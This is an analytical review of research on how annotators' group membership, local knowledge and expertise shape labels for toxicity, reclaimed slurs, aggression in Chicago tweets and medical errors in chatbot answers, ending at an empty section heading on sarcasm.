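An annotator's group membership is separate from the speaker's. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected labels from both members and non-members of the group each post was about. The posts covered eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, Mexican, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people, and women. The team took 2,520 posts from Toxigen, a collection of machine-written statements about minorities. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then wrote a harmful and a benign conversation around each post, with a comment before it and a reply after it. After the team discarded the poor conversations, 4,302 posts with an invented conversation remained,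 which together with the originals made 6,822.

The 828 annotators all lived in the United States. Three members of the targeted group and three non-members rated each post from 1 to 5 for how toxic it would be to that group, and scores above 3 counted as toxic. The in-group and out-group labels differed on 27.5% of the posts.

Suvarna and colleagues divide these differences into *missed harm*, which the in-group sees and the out-group does not, and *amplified harm*, which the out-group sees in a post the in-group considers benign. Amplified harm was more common for posts about women, LGBTQ+ people, Jewish people and Black people. Missed harm was more common for posts about Asian people, and the two were about equally common for posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that Americans may have become especially sensitive about some of these groups, so that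 outsiders overestimate the harm. This is plausible, though they did not ask annotators for their reasons. Their terms are also accurate only if the in-group's label is correct. Someone who trusted the out-group more could describe missed harm as oversensitivity by the in-group.

How impressive is 27.5%? Two sets of three annotators will disagree on some posts even if they come from the same population. The alphas in this dataset run from 0.30 to 0.47, with an average of about 0.36, and about 40% of posts count as toxic. Suppose each post has its own probability *p* that an annotator will call it toxic. The majority of three annotators will then call it toxic with probability

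3*p*² − 2*p*³

If *p* follows a beta distribution across posts, with an average of 40% and a spread that matches an alpha of 0.36, two trios of annotators from the same population would disagree on about 23% of posts. This estimate is crude because the published alphas mix in-group and out-group annotators and the real labels came from five-point ratings. But it suggests that ordinary disagreement between individuals could produce most of the 27.5%.

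The direction of the differences is better evidence. Chance would produce missed and amplified harm about equally often, but for several groups one was clearly more common than the other. The differences between in-group and out-group ratings were also statistically significant, though weaker for posts about Latino and Mexican people.

A machine wrote the Toxigen posts, so they have no real speaker whom an insider might recognise. An earlier Google project, described in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022), sampled 25,500 comments that people had written on news articles. A third mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people and a third mentioned neither. The team formed what it called specialised rater pools, one of African American annotators and one of LGBTQ annotators, plus a control pool of people who were neither. Five people from each pool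 rated every comment, producing 382,500 sets of ratings.

Some of the comments that divided the pools most show what missed and amplified harm look like in practice.

| Comment | Control pool calling it toxic | Specialised pool calling it toxic |
|---|---|---|
| A complaint that a story left out that a killer was black and the victims white, ending "Jus' sayin'" | 0% | 100% (African American) |
| "Let me guess, he's 'mentally ill,' not a terrorist, because he's white" | 100% | 0% (African American) |
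| A claim that a gay priest sacrifices nothing by giving up a wife and family | 0% | 80% (LGBTQ) |
| "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" | 80% | 0% (LGBTQ) |

The complaint about the killer contains no rude word but insults black people by implication. The remark about the white gunman sounds aggressive but mocks a double standard. Readers who have seen this kind of remark before are more likely to understand both. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) describes a study that uses only posts like the first, which an unfamiliar reader could take for a factual claim or a policy concern. A post qualifies only if someone with experience of the targeted group would plausibly interpret it differently, not just be more sensitive to the same meaning. Because the study focuses on the hardest cases, any effect it finds will be an upper bound for ordinary text.

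Most comments did not divide the pools as sharply as those in the table. The African American and control pools differed by at least one point on the four-point toxicity scale for 12.4% of comments, and the LGBTQ and control pools for 12.5%. For threats and profanity, the figure was below 1%. The differences went in both directions about equally, so they largely cancelled out in the averages. The control pool's odds of calling a comment more toxic were 0.957 times the LGBTQ pool's, so if LGBTQ annotators called 10% of comments toxic, the control pool would call about 9.6% toxic. Toxicity ratings did not differ significantly between the African American and control pools. Someone who compared only the averages would conclude that the annotators' identity hardly mattered, and would miss the comments in the table.

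Goyal and colleagues stress that 71% of the comments with large differences mentioned one of the identities, compared with about 50% of those with no difference. However, two thirds of the sample mentioned an identity by design, so 71% is only slightly more than a random selection would give. Recruitment may also have made differences harder to find. Candidates had to score at least 75% on a 50-question screening test that explained their mistakes. The test avoided ambiguous questions about the two groups, but it still selected people who had roughly the same idea of toxicity.

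### Adding the surrounding conversation

Annotators have to guess less about the speaker if they can see what came before a comment. "You people are disgusting" may be an attack on a minority or a reply to someone who has just attacked one. Several studies have measured how often seeing this context changes a label, and the results depend a good deal on the source of the comments.

In *Toxicity Detection* (2020), context changed the perceived toxicity of only 13 of 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Nine were judged toxic only with context, and four only without it. By contrast, *Graphically Speaking* (2025) describes a study of 8,000 tweets from the Founta dataset in which showing the whole preceding thread reduced the share labelled abusive from 18% to 10%. A larger experiment, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), compared labels for 10,000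 posts with and without the previous post in the thread. Adding the previous post left most scores unchanged, and those that changed usually fell.

Context probably makes a comment seem less toxic when it shows that the comment is a joke, a quotation or part of an argument between friends, and more toxic when it shows that a harmless-looking reply agrees with something vile. The more common effect would differ between Wikipedia editors and Twitter users.

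Some label changes have nothing to do with context. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) examined tweets that the same group of annotators had labelled twice, three months apart, first without and then with the preceding tweets. The label changed for 12% of the tweets. In 31% of the changed cases the researchers reviewed, context did not seem to be the reason. For example, annotators had made a mistake in one of the rounds, or the tweet was unclear with or without context.

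Showing annotators the comment being answered most clearly benefits people who argue against hate speech. In *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (2022), crowdworkers labelled comments as hate, counter-hate or neutral, with and without seeing the comment each one answered. Of the comments labelled counter-hate in context, only 26.2% received the same label when annotators saw them alone. Another 55.1% were labelled neutral, and 18.7% were labelled hate, so a dataset labelled without context would have included that last group as examples of the hate they opposed.

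The invented conversations in ModelCitizens made in-group and out-group annotators agree more often on posts about Asian and Black people, but less often on posts about the other six groups, mainly because the out-group missed more of the harm that the in-group saw. Adding context also tended to change labels from benign to toxic for posts about Muslims, women or Black people, and from toxic to benign for posts about the other groups. These results are hard to apply to real discussions because they depend on what GPT-4o wrote. Suvarna and colleagues acknowledge that real conversations would be better. A real thread may also show that two people are friends or that the writer belongs to the group under discussion, which a generated comment could do only by accident.

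Annotators can disagree about a comment even when they see the real thread it came from. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had native speakers of six languages label nearly 3,000 Reddit comments, each shown within its original thread. When the researchers examined apparent disagreements, they often found that each annotator had a defensible interpretation.

### Should in-group labels be the gold labels?

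If members of a group and outsiders label the same post differently, a dataset's designers have to decide whose label to use. A majority vote will usually match the outsiders' label, because most minorities are a small part of a general pool of annotators. Goyal and colleagues propose specialised rater pools as the standard for toxicity datasets. Suvarna and colleagues go further and use the in-group's label as the gold label for both training and testing.

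There are two main arguments for giving more weight to labels from members of the targeted group. Members are more likely to recognise a reclaimed word or a coded insult. It is also fairer, because they suffer most if a system lets abuse through or deletes their own posts. The fairness argument does not depend on members being better at the task, since a group might reasonably claim the right to decide what insults it even if outsiders could predict its answers perfectly.

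There is little evidence that in-group labels make better classifiers. Suvarna and colleagues trained the same small language model on three versions of the labels and tested each resulting classifier against in-group labels. Accuracy was 75.2% with in-group training labels, 72.3% with out-group labels and 74.9% with a majority vote of both. On the 669 test posts, training on in-group labels gave about two more correct classifications than the majority vote and about 19 more than out-group labels. Some advantage was to be expected, because the test labels also came from in-group annotators.

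Goyal and colleagues also trained a classifier on each pool's labels. On HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech detectors, they measured the probability that each classifier would score a random hateful text above a random harmless one. This probability was 0.792 for the LGBTQ pool's classifier, 0.746 for the control pool's and 0.709 for the African American pool's. The order was the same on a set of artificial comments. It reversed on real news comments, where the African American pool's classifier scored 0.914, the control pool's 0.903 and the LGBTQ pool's 0.869. As Goyal and colleagues point out, specialised pools had not labelled the test sets, so the scores partly measure agreement with other annotators.

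A more basic objection is that an in-group may not share a single label. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* ("if you know, you know"), Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) had members of three communities judge 100 posts each. LGBTQ+ annotators judged posts containing an anti-gay slur (the f-word), Black annotators judged posts containing the n-word, and women judged posts containing "bitch". Two of the researchers, Christina Chance and Saadia Gabriel, had also worked on ModelCitizens, so the arguments for and against in-group gold labels come partly from the same people.

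Agreement was low on every question, as the values of Krippendorff's alpha show.

| Question | F-word | B-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of reclamation is this, if any? | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Whom is the slur directed at? | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| What is the main context? | 0.13 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| Should a system report it, if the author is in-group? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
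| Should a system report it, if the author is out-group? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

The highest value, 0.33, is about half the usual threshold of 0.67. Annotators found it particularly hard to say how a slur was reclaimed. The study distinguished pride in belonging to a group from camaraderie between its members. For some posts, annotators could not imagine any reclaimed use.

Background knowledge also varied within each community. One tweet joked about women who "want a lemonade moment". One reader connected it with Beyoncé, whose album *Lemonade* came out in 2016, and another thought it was nonsense. Some posts with the f-word were about cigarettes, as in British slang, and at least one post with the b-word was about a dog.

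Interviews with seven of the annotators revealed differences that more context would not resolve. A trans interviewee did not consider the f-word theirs to reclaim, because they associated its reclamation with gay men. The study's categories could not record that this person is in-group if the group is LGBTQ+ people but out-group if it is gay men. Another interviewee had grown up in Nigeria, where other slurs were more common than the n-word. Both people interviewed about the n-word said their limits on using it had changed as they moved between communities and learned more of its history.

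Chance and colleagues conclude that in-group annotation is not enough to produce reliable labels, but their data only partly support this. Each slur had between six and nine annotators (the paper is inconsistent about which slurs had which number), all recruited through organisations for AI researchers and none trained for the task. The b-word set was also missing almost 12% of its required answers, some because an annotator did not feel entitled to judge a post that also insulted another group. More importantly, the study had no out-group annotators, so it cannot show whether outsiders would have agreed any better. Members may still be the best judges available despite their low agreement.

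Alpha can also be low when nearly everybody gives the same answer, because a few dissenting answers can then bring it down to zero. This might explain the alpha of −0.06 for posts in which an out-group author uses the n-word, if most annotators wanted those posts reported.

QueerReclaimLex's annotators also belonged to the targeted community and also judged slurs as if an in-group speaker had written them, yet their kappa was 0.80. Each post had only two annotators, and the researchers had removed the posts with the sharpest disputes. The annotators also had a detailed definition of harm, which can make people agree on a label without changing how they feel about the word. Chance and colleagues instead asked annotators whether they would personally want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech.

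Someone building a dataset may not have to choose between in-group gold labels and an ordinary majority vote. There is good reason to include members of the targeted group among the annotators, because others can miss harm, and to keep each person's answer, because members disagree with each other. If four out of nine women would report a post, a label of 44% gives a developer more information than "not hateful" does.

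### Which speaker a toxicity score fits

Chance and colleagues also used their labels to examine Perspective, the toxicity detector that had given high scores to sentences in African American English. Perspective receives only the text, so it returns the same score whoever the author is. The annotators had said separately what they would want for an in-group and an out-group author, so the score can be compared with both sets of answers to see which is closer.

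The measure, which they call average total variation, is simple:

ATV = (1/*n*) × Σ | share of annotators who would report post *i* − Perspective's score for post *i* |

The sum runs over all *n* posts with a given slur, and Perspective's score is its estimate of how likely a post is to be an identity attack. A low value means the scores are close to the annotators' answers. If Perspective gives a post 0.75 and one annotator in six would report it from a Black author, the distance is |0.17 − 0.75| = 0.58. If five in six would report it from anyone else, the distance for those authors is |0.83 − 0.75| = 0.08.

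| Slur | In-group author | Out-group author |
|---|---|---|
| N-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| B-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| F-word | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| All three | 0.30 | 0.22 |

For posts containing the n-word, the gap between Perspective's scores and the scores Black annotators wanted is three times as large when the author is Black as when the author is not. The posts with the largest gaps included an exclamation that somebody had "DOUBLED DOWN" and a line about people having feelings too. Perspective scored another post in the set, a paraphrased lyric by the rapper Noname, as an attack.

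Chance and colleagues say the overall figures confirm that Perspective works as if authors were out-group members, but the n-word alone accounts for that result. The averages for the other two slurs are nearly the same for in-group authors (about 0.25) and out-group authors (about 0.26). Under both assumptions, the scores fit the f-word poorly and the b-word fairly well, perhaps because people of all kinds use the b-word and the author's identity matters less.

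Perspective gave none of the 100 n-word posts a score below 0.40. A system that had only learned to react to the word would produce the same pattern, since annotators also wanted most of these posts reported when the author was an outsider. The result therefore does not mean that Perspective contains any representation of a white author, though the effect on a Black user is the same either way. The comparison is also weakened by treating Perspective's score as a well-calibrated probability and comparing it with answers to a slightly different question. Someone may recognise a post as an attack on a group and still not want a machine to report it.

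### Telling a classifier who the author is

If labels depend on the speaker, information about the author should help a classifier. MultiPRIDE, a 2026 competition in the Italian evaluation campaign EVALITA, tested this with reclaimed slurs. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 4,983 social media posts in Italian, Spanish and English. Five annotators judged whether each post used an LGBTQ-related term in a reclaimed way, and a majority vote decided the label. The organisers tried to balance the annotators by gender and by whether they identified as LGBTQ+. Agreement between annotators, measured by alpha, was 0.60 for Italian, 0.30 for Spanish and 0.16 for English.

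Nineteen teams took part. In Task A, their systems could use only the post. In Task B, for Italian and Spanish, they could also use the author's profile biography. The organisers ranked the systems by macro F1, which averages how well a system identifies reclaimed uses and other uses. A perfect score is 1.

The biographies mostly did not help, although author information had in an earlier EVALITA competition and Ferrando and colleagues expected the same here. Of the 24 entries with scores for both tasks, including the organisers' own baselines, 15 did worse with the biography and nine did better. The largest gain was about 0.03 and the largest loss about 0.15. With biographies, the best score rose from 0.898 to 0.902 in Italian and fell from 0.778 to 0.738 in Spanish.

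The teams blamed the biographies, many of which contained generic remarks such as "Music lover" or "Madrid" that diluted the useful signals in the post. One Spanish author's tweet revealed much more about his identity than his biography did. He tweeted that he had woken up "más marica" (more of a queer) than usual, while his biography said only that he was an architect in Popayán, Colombia.

The organisers' selection of posts probably also made biographies less useful. They searched for LGBTQ-related terms and then for words such as "pride" and "rainbow", so many posts already contained clues about the author. In Italian, the term alone often indicated whether its use was reclaimed. All 61 uses of "forcio" and its variants in the test data, apparently playful respellings of the slur "frocio", were reclaimed, whereas 451 of the 456 uses of "trans" were not. A classifier that had learned these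 patterns would gain little from knowing the author. The results are therefore better evidence about short biographies and this selection of posts than about whether the speaker's identity matters.

For their entry, *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) used a large language model to judge from each tweet and its author's biography whether the author seemed to belong to the LGBTQ+ community or to support it. They trained one network on those judgements and combined it, using learned weights, with a second network for detecting reclaimed slurs. On their development data, the combined system scored 0.88 for Italian and 0.64 for Spanish, while a simpler system that took only the tweet and biography as input scored 0.90 and 0.67. The differences were not statistically significant.

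The model judged about 40% of the authors to be affiliated with the community, but only 19% of the Italian posts and 15% of the Spanish ones used a slur in a reclaimed way. Belonging to the group isn't enough to make a use reclaimed, which fits the QueerReclaimLex annotators' view that an in-group speaker can still use a slur to hurt someone. The method is also somewhat circular. If a friendly use of a slur is part of the evidence that an author is gay, the author's supposed identity adds little to the information the classifier already had.

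Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge that guessing risks invading privacy and stereotyping people, and they used the guesses only for training. Chance and colleagues reject predicting authors' identities even to improve hate speech detection, because the same technology supports surveillance. A platform that knew which users were gay could misjudge fewer of their posts, but it would also hold a list of gay users.

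## Annotators with local, activist or medical knowledge

Annotators' knowledge affects their labels, as does membership of a targeted group. A resident may recognise a local rapper's lyrics, an activist may have seen the same coded insult many times, and a doctor may notice a wrong dose. Annotators like these often label texts differently from people hired without regard to what they know.

Annotators with local, activist or medical knowledge may label a text differently because they know a fact that changes what it means. Or they may understand the text exactly as others do but require more or less evidence before calling it aggressive, sexist or wrong. In principle, researchers can easily tell which reason applies by giving the other annotators the missing fact and seeing whether they change their labels. If two people can both see a gun in a photograph and only one of them calls it aggressive,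 telling them more about the gun may not resolve the disagreement. Researchers seldom run this test, so they usually have to infer the reason from the pattern of labels.

### Local meanings in tweets from Chicago

Researchers at Columbia University wanted to build a system to detect aggression and grief in tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago, so that outreach workers could step in before violence broke out. They collected tweets from people connected with Gakirah Barnes, a 17-year-old gang member who died in April 2014. Much of the language was specific to the city or even to a neighbourhood.

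Frey, Patton and colleagues (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion*, report that the project hired two young men who had left gangs to interpret 185 of the tweets. One tweet appeared to deny involvement in a killing. The men recognised it as a lyric by the Chicago rapper Lil Durk, so the user may only have been listening to music. Local knowledge could also make a tweet look worse. A user who wrote "Jay Smokin" seemed to be talking about marijuana, but "Jay" was a rival whom the user had allegedly killed. Naming the drug after him insulted his gang and boasted about his death.

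At first, the men did not think of this as expertise. They left important details out of their notes because they assumed everyone knew them. They learned what needed explaining by annotating tweets alongside people who didn't know the area. They also sometimes disagreed with each other, since each had his own experience of gangs and neighbourhoods.

Social work students then learned from these interpretations. One student learned that "clapped" means shot and "lacking" means caught off guard, or without a gun, and used this to work out a tweet that neither man had seen. Residents can therefore teach outsiders this kind of factual knowledge, although it goes out of date as local conflicts change.

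The students used Contextual Analysis of Social Media (CASM). An annotator first interprets a post without any context, which exposes their assumptions. The annotator then looks up unfamiliar words and examines the author, the author's contacts, any offline events the post mentions, how far the post has spread and how people responded. Finally, the annotator interprets the post again, compares the two interpretations and gives the evidence for the second. Two students labelled each tweet, and a local or academic expert settled their disagreements.

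CASM can change the standard annotators apply as well as give them facts. It encourages researchers to consider that anger may express grief instead of automatically treating it as aggression, according to All Tech Is Human's *Mitigating AI Harms on Marginalized Populations*, an account of remarks by the project's leader, Desmond Patton. Young people of colour on the project contributed this idea. It informs annotators about how people grieve, but also gives them a reason to label fewer tweets as aggressive.

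### Two residents and two students

Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019), in *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, measured how much local background affected labels. Two Chicagoans and two students labelled the same 1,851 tweets, all with images, for aggression, loss and substance use.

A violence prevention organisation in Chicago chose the residents for their knowledge of local language and gang activity and their use of Twitter. One was an African American man from the community in his early twenties, and the other was an African American woman in her late twenties who did outreach work for the organisation. A researcher showed them how to use the software but did not define the three labels, because the team wanted to learn how the residents would define them.

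The students were two women in their early twenties, one African American and one white, studying for a master's degree in social work. The team chose them for their experience with adolescents, criminal justice and young people of colour. Their training covered the area's geography, its gang rivalries and the ethics of the work. They then spent a week looking through the profiles, posts, photos and videos of 20 of the Twitter users, without interacting with them. In the second week they practised on 100 posts, and an experienced annotator reviewed their mistakes.

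The table gives the correlations between the annotators' labels. A correlation of 1 would mean that they always gave the same label, and 0 that their labels were unrelated.

| Annotators compared | Aggression | Loss | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two students | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| The two residents | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Students and residents | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

For loss and substance use, the students as a pair agreed with the residents at least as well as the residents agreed with each other. The two groups differed on aggression, a label the students applied to 2.9% and 4.8% of the tweets and the residents to 13.4% and 20.3%.

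The published figures allow a rough reconstruction of how these labels overlapped, counting a tweet as aggressive for a pair if either member labeled it so. Both pairs found aggression in about 105 tweets, only the residents in about 330 more, and only the students in about 20. The residents therefore found aggression in most of the tweets that the students labeled aggressive. Because the residents used the label so much more often, the correlation could not have exceeded about 0.48 even if they had agreed with every one of the students' aggression labels. The observed correlation of 0.38 therefore mostly reflects this difference in frequency.

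The students' correlation with each other has a different explanation. They agreed on fewer than 20 aggressive tweets and disagreed on about 105. Over half of the disagreements were about tweets with a handgun in the picture. One student was much more likely than the other to call these tweets aggressive. Since both students could see the gun, they probably differed over whether displaying a gun is aggressive.

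### What the residents recognised

In interviews about 60 of the tweets, the residents explained some of their labels. One recognised a handmade card as the kind people send from prison, which was a reason to label the tweet as loss. Both identified the faces in a drawing as well-known local rappers who had been killed. They said a photograph of people queuing outside a house showed a place that sold drugs.

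These are clear cases of extra knowledge, but they explain little of the statistical gap. The prison card concerned loss, and presumably the dead rappers did too, but the two pairs agreed most on the loss label. Patton and colleagues acknowledge that such details are infrequent. They may matter a great deal when interpreting a single tweet and still hardly change a correlation over the 1,849 tweets that all four people labeled.

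Hand signs matter far more. "Throwing up" a gang's sign shows allegiance to the gang, and "throwing down" the sign shows disrespect. The 572 tweets with pictures of hand gestures made up 31% of the total but accounted for about two thirds of the disagreements between students and residents over aggression. The students were no more likely to find aggression in a tweet when it contained a hand gesture, so adding more students probably would not have revealed that the gestures mattered.

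Annotators can label hand signs differently because of what they know or what they count as aggression. Some may not know that a sign insults a rival gang, while others may understand that a sign only shows allegiance but disagree about whether that is aggressive. The residents disagreed with each other about twice as often on tweets with hand gestures as on tweets in general.

The clearest difference in standards concerned substance use. When a picture contained a joint, the students and residents disagreed in about a quarter of cases. In roughly 95% of those disagreements, the students chose "substance use" and the residents didn't. The residents surely knew what a joint was, but they may have thought the tweet was about something else.

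Patton and colleagues also suggest that the gap in aggression labels reflects different standards. Residents have reason to use the label generously, because somebody they know could die if they overlook a threat. The students may have hesitated to apply it to young Black people for fear of reinforcing a stereotype. This explanation fits the numbers well, but the team did not test it. Training could also explain the gap, because the students had practised looking for alternative interpretations, while the residents had been free to follow their own idea of aggression.

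Each group had only two people, so a personal habit can look like a difference between groups. One resident used the aggression label 50% more often than the other. The residents worked quickly, returning the whole dataset within 48 hours on average, and admitted in the interviews that they had sometimes selected the wrong label by accident. The study had no independent evidence of what the people tweeting had meant or whether violence followed, so it cannot establish that the residents were right about the 330 or so tweets that only they called aggressive.

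The disagreements are useful even when it is unclear who was right. A simple statistical model, given only the objects in each picture, learned from 50 tweets to predict which others the students and residents would disagree on. Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was about 0.55, compared with 0.25 for guessing at the right overall rate. A project with little access to residents could use such a model to send them the tweets where their opinion is most likely to differ from the students'.

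### Activists and paid crowdworkers

Annotators who know more about a subject sometimes label less text as harmful. Zeerak Waseem's *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (2016) compared labels from feminist and anti-racist activists with labels from workers on CrowdFlower, a marketplace for small online tasks. Both groups labelled the same 6,909 tweets as racist, sexist, both or neither. The crowdworkers were more likely than the activists to label a tweet as hate speech.

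The activists' knowledge could explain this, since activists would probably recognise quoted abuse and reclaimed slurs as harmless. The activists may instead have had a narrower definition of racism and sexism. Someone who has thought about sexism as a system of disadvantage might not call a crude joke sexist, even if a crowdworker would do so simply because it mentions women. The labels alone are compatible with both explanations.

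Waseem also trained classifiers on each group's labels, and those trained on the activists' labels performed better. This is a practical reason to hire people who know the subject, but it is weaker evidence that their labels are correct, because classifiers learn most easily from consistent labels, and consistent labels can still be wrong. When crowdworkers all agreed on a tweet, their labels were nearly as useful as the activists'. Waseem therefore proposed saving the activists' time for tweets on which crowdworkers disagreed.

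This division of labour works if crowdworkers disagree about the tweets they find difficult, but it fails when they all lack the same fact, as with the Chicago students and the hand signs. The news comments that no control annotator in the Google study called toxic suggest that such cases also occur outside Chicago.

Some annotators' expertise consists mainly of knowing the guidelines. In *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse*, Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen (2025) and five crowdworkers judged whether comments from banned Reddit forums inappropriately targeted a person or group. Agreement was higher between the three researchers (average kappa 0.58) than between the crowdworkers (0.36). The researchers attribute the gap to expertise and experience. However, they had also refined the guidelines through several rounds of discussion among themselves,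 which would have made their standards more alike whatever they knew about online abuse.

The crowdworkers' majority vote agreed with the researchers' final labels as closely as individual researchers agreed with each other (0.58 in both cases). Much of the disagreement among crowdworkers therefore seems to have been individual variation that a vote could remove.

### Medical errors and the people who find them

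The effect of knowledge looks easier to isolate in medicine, because annotators can check many claims against published sources. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) studied how well different people find factual errors in chatbots' answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and infectious diseases in children. Three chatbots wrote 541 answers, 140 of them in response to a prompt designed to introduce an error.

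The first annotators were eight medical professionals, six students in medical training and six AI researchers. They rated each answer as a whole and then went through it section by section. Students and researchers had to find at least one source for each answer, while professionals could rely on what they already knew.

Annotators all agreed that 1,741 sections contained a claim. They disagreed about whether 402 of those sections contained an error, and unanimously found an error in only six. Those unanimous labels alone would suggest that errors are extremely rare.

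Cecil and Freedman then asked GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, to look for errors, and sent 834 sections to new people for *adjudication*, a further judgement on disputed labels. In nearly all of these sections, the first annotators had disagreed with one another or with GPT-5. The adjudicators were 21 medical experts, who answered from their own knowledge, and 156 fact-checkers, who had to look for published evidence. The recruitment company had checked the experts' professional certificates, and the fact-checkers had passed a skills test.

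During adjudication, the medical experts found errors in 692 of the 834 sections, and the fact-checkers found errors in 596. Only 2% of GPT-5's error reports were correct according to the first annotators' unanimous labels, so it would have looked useless as an error detector, but 90% were correct according to labels that included either group's adjudications.

The first annotators had missed most of these errors, and the medical professionals had missed more than anyone else.

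| First annotators | Errors found, by medical experts' labels | Errors found, by fact-checkers' labels |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 37% | 35% |
| Students in medical training | 22% | 23% |
| Medical professionals | 12% | 11% |

This does not mean that AI researchers know more medicine. The groups labelled different but partly overlapping sets of sections, which were not assigned at random. Cecil and Freedman suggest that professionals relied more on background knowledge, since they did not have to look anything up. A confident reader may miss a wrong figure that a less confident one would check. Professionals may also have applied a different standard, ignoring mistakes that they thought would not harm a patient.

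The medical experts who adjudicated, by contrast, were more likely to find errors than the fact-checkers. In about 18% of the sections the medical experts found an error and the fact-checkers did not, and in 9% the reverse was true. Clinicians found the fewest errors when reading whole answers and the most when judging passages that someone had already questioned. The two sets of clinicians were different people, but the contrast suggests that the task mattered at least as much as medical training.

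### How much adjudication can settle

Some of the adjudicators' labels partly measure how serious a reported error would be if it were real, so they are not simply errors that the first annotators missed. The adjudicators, who were medical experts, gave an initial opinion and then saw the comments of earlier annotators and GPT-5. Those who had found no error, or had said they needed to do research, judged the section again, with instructions to assume that the comments were correct. By the published percentages, nearly a quarter of the experts' error labels came from this second step. When experts had said they needed to do research, they accepted an error in all but two of those sections.

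The experts had found errors in 65% of cases before reading any comments, so the comments cannot account for most of the result. They thought more than half of those initial errors would hinder a patient's actions or understanding. But the first annotators had also worked to a different standard. Their instructions did not require them to verify references, whereas the medical experts were told that a non-existent publication could count as a minor error. The first annotators' section labels also did not cover missing information, but adjudicators could see comments about it. About a fifth of the sections in which the medical experts found an error had comments about citations, and a similar share had comments about missing information.

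Knowledge and standards can be hard to separate even for a single medical claim. The first annotators' guidelines included an example answer that listed Kawasaki disease among common causes of a rash with fever. The disease does cause those symptoms but is rare, and the guidelines classed the answer as misleading about risk. Two doctors who know the disease is rare could still disagree about whether listing it there is an error.

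When two medical experts judged the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.05. The alpha is low partly because either expert rarely found a section free of errors, but there is still little evidence that a second expert would pick out the same few sections as error-free. Adjudicators saw only sections that someone or something had flagged, so unflagged errors stayed in the data as correct statements, except for some that the researchers had planted.

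Cecil and Freedman found a similar pattern in MedExpert, an existing dataset in which specialists had marked errors in answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. GPT-5 flagged 65 sections that the specialists had left unmarked, and medical adjudicators confirmed errors in 51 of them. Some errors were potentially harmful, such as a claim about how much bleeding is normal after amniocentesis, a test that takes fluid from the womb. Others, such as a claim about the use of stirrups during the test, were probably too trivial for specialists looking for clinical harm. Flagging these trivial errors is better described as applying a different standard than as finding errors the specialists missed.

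### Players, moderators and outsiders

Online communities have local knowledge too, and some of their language can be unintelligible to outsiders. *CONDA* (2021) compared four people who played video games with two who did not. All six labelled chat messages from the multiplayer game Dota as explicitly toxic, implicitly toxic, about an action in the game, or something else. Implicit toxicity included harmless-looking expressions that players use to tell opponents they were too easy to beat.

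Fleiss' kappa, an agreement coefficient for more than two annotators, was 0.785 among the four players and 0.755 for all six annotators. The difference is small partly because the players are in both groups. Nine of the 15 possible pairs of annotators include a non-player, and agreement in those nine would have to average roughly 0.735 to bring the overall average down to 0.755. *CONDA* attributes the difference to the non-players' poor understanding of the game and its vocabulary. This is plausible, but with only two non-players, one careless annotator could also have caused it.

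Players can also differ from outsiders in how much abuse they consider a normal part of a game, and recruitment often selects for both knowledge and standards. *ToxBuster* (2023) accepted only annotators who had played the relevant game against other people for at least 16 hours in the past year, then used a pilot to select those who understood the task and shared its definition of toxicity. High agreement among people selected this way could come from their experience, their shared definition or both. The kappa of 0.87 for toxicity in *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of communities around romance games aimed mainly at women, has the same possible explanations. Two annotators with over six years' experience of playing the games led the labelling, and they used a codebook to judge whether language was likely to drive others away.

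Some community terms have meanings that ordinary dictionaries don't give. Wikipedia's editors, for example, distinguish damaging edits made in "good faith" from vandalism. *ORES* (2019), which describes a system that helps them review changes, notes that "good faith" has a specific local meaning. An outsider who labels an edit has to learn the editors' standard as well as the facts of the edit.

Members may not know or share the standard their moderators apply. Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView*, studied a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. Members strongly supported the forum's written rules, but the correlation between their opinions and the moderators' decisions was only 0.14 to 0.45, depending on the rule.

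Koshy and colleagues also asked members to predict what the moderators would do, which comes close to separating whether members knew the moderators' standard from whether they shared it. If members knew the standard and merely disagreed with it, their predictions should have matched the moderators' decisions much more closely than their own opinions did. The correlations were only slightly higher for predictions than for opinions. Many members evidently did not know how moderators applied the rules, so a conscious difference in values cannot fully explain their low agreement with moderators.

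Researchers can teach outsiders a community's standard directly. In *Venire* (2024), crowdworkers answered practice questions that showed moderators' decisions with short explanations, then applied a real forum rule to comments from the forum's moderation records. This training gives annotators a better idea of what the moderators want, but moderators may disagree. *The Gray Area* (2026) examines Reddit comments on which two or more moderators took contradictory actions, including cases where one human moderator reversed another. What crowdworkers learned from such comments would depend on which moderator's decision they saw.

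## Writers' intentions and annotators' guesses

Researchers usually can't check an annotator's guess about a writer's purpose because they can't ask the writer. Some have therefore recruited writers and asked them what they meant or felt. Annotators then label the same texts without seeing the writers' answers, and the researchers compare the labels with those answers. Most of this work concerns sarcasm, emotions and political opinions.

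### Sarcasm that annotators missed or imagined

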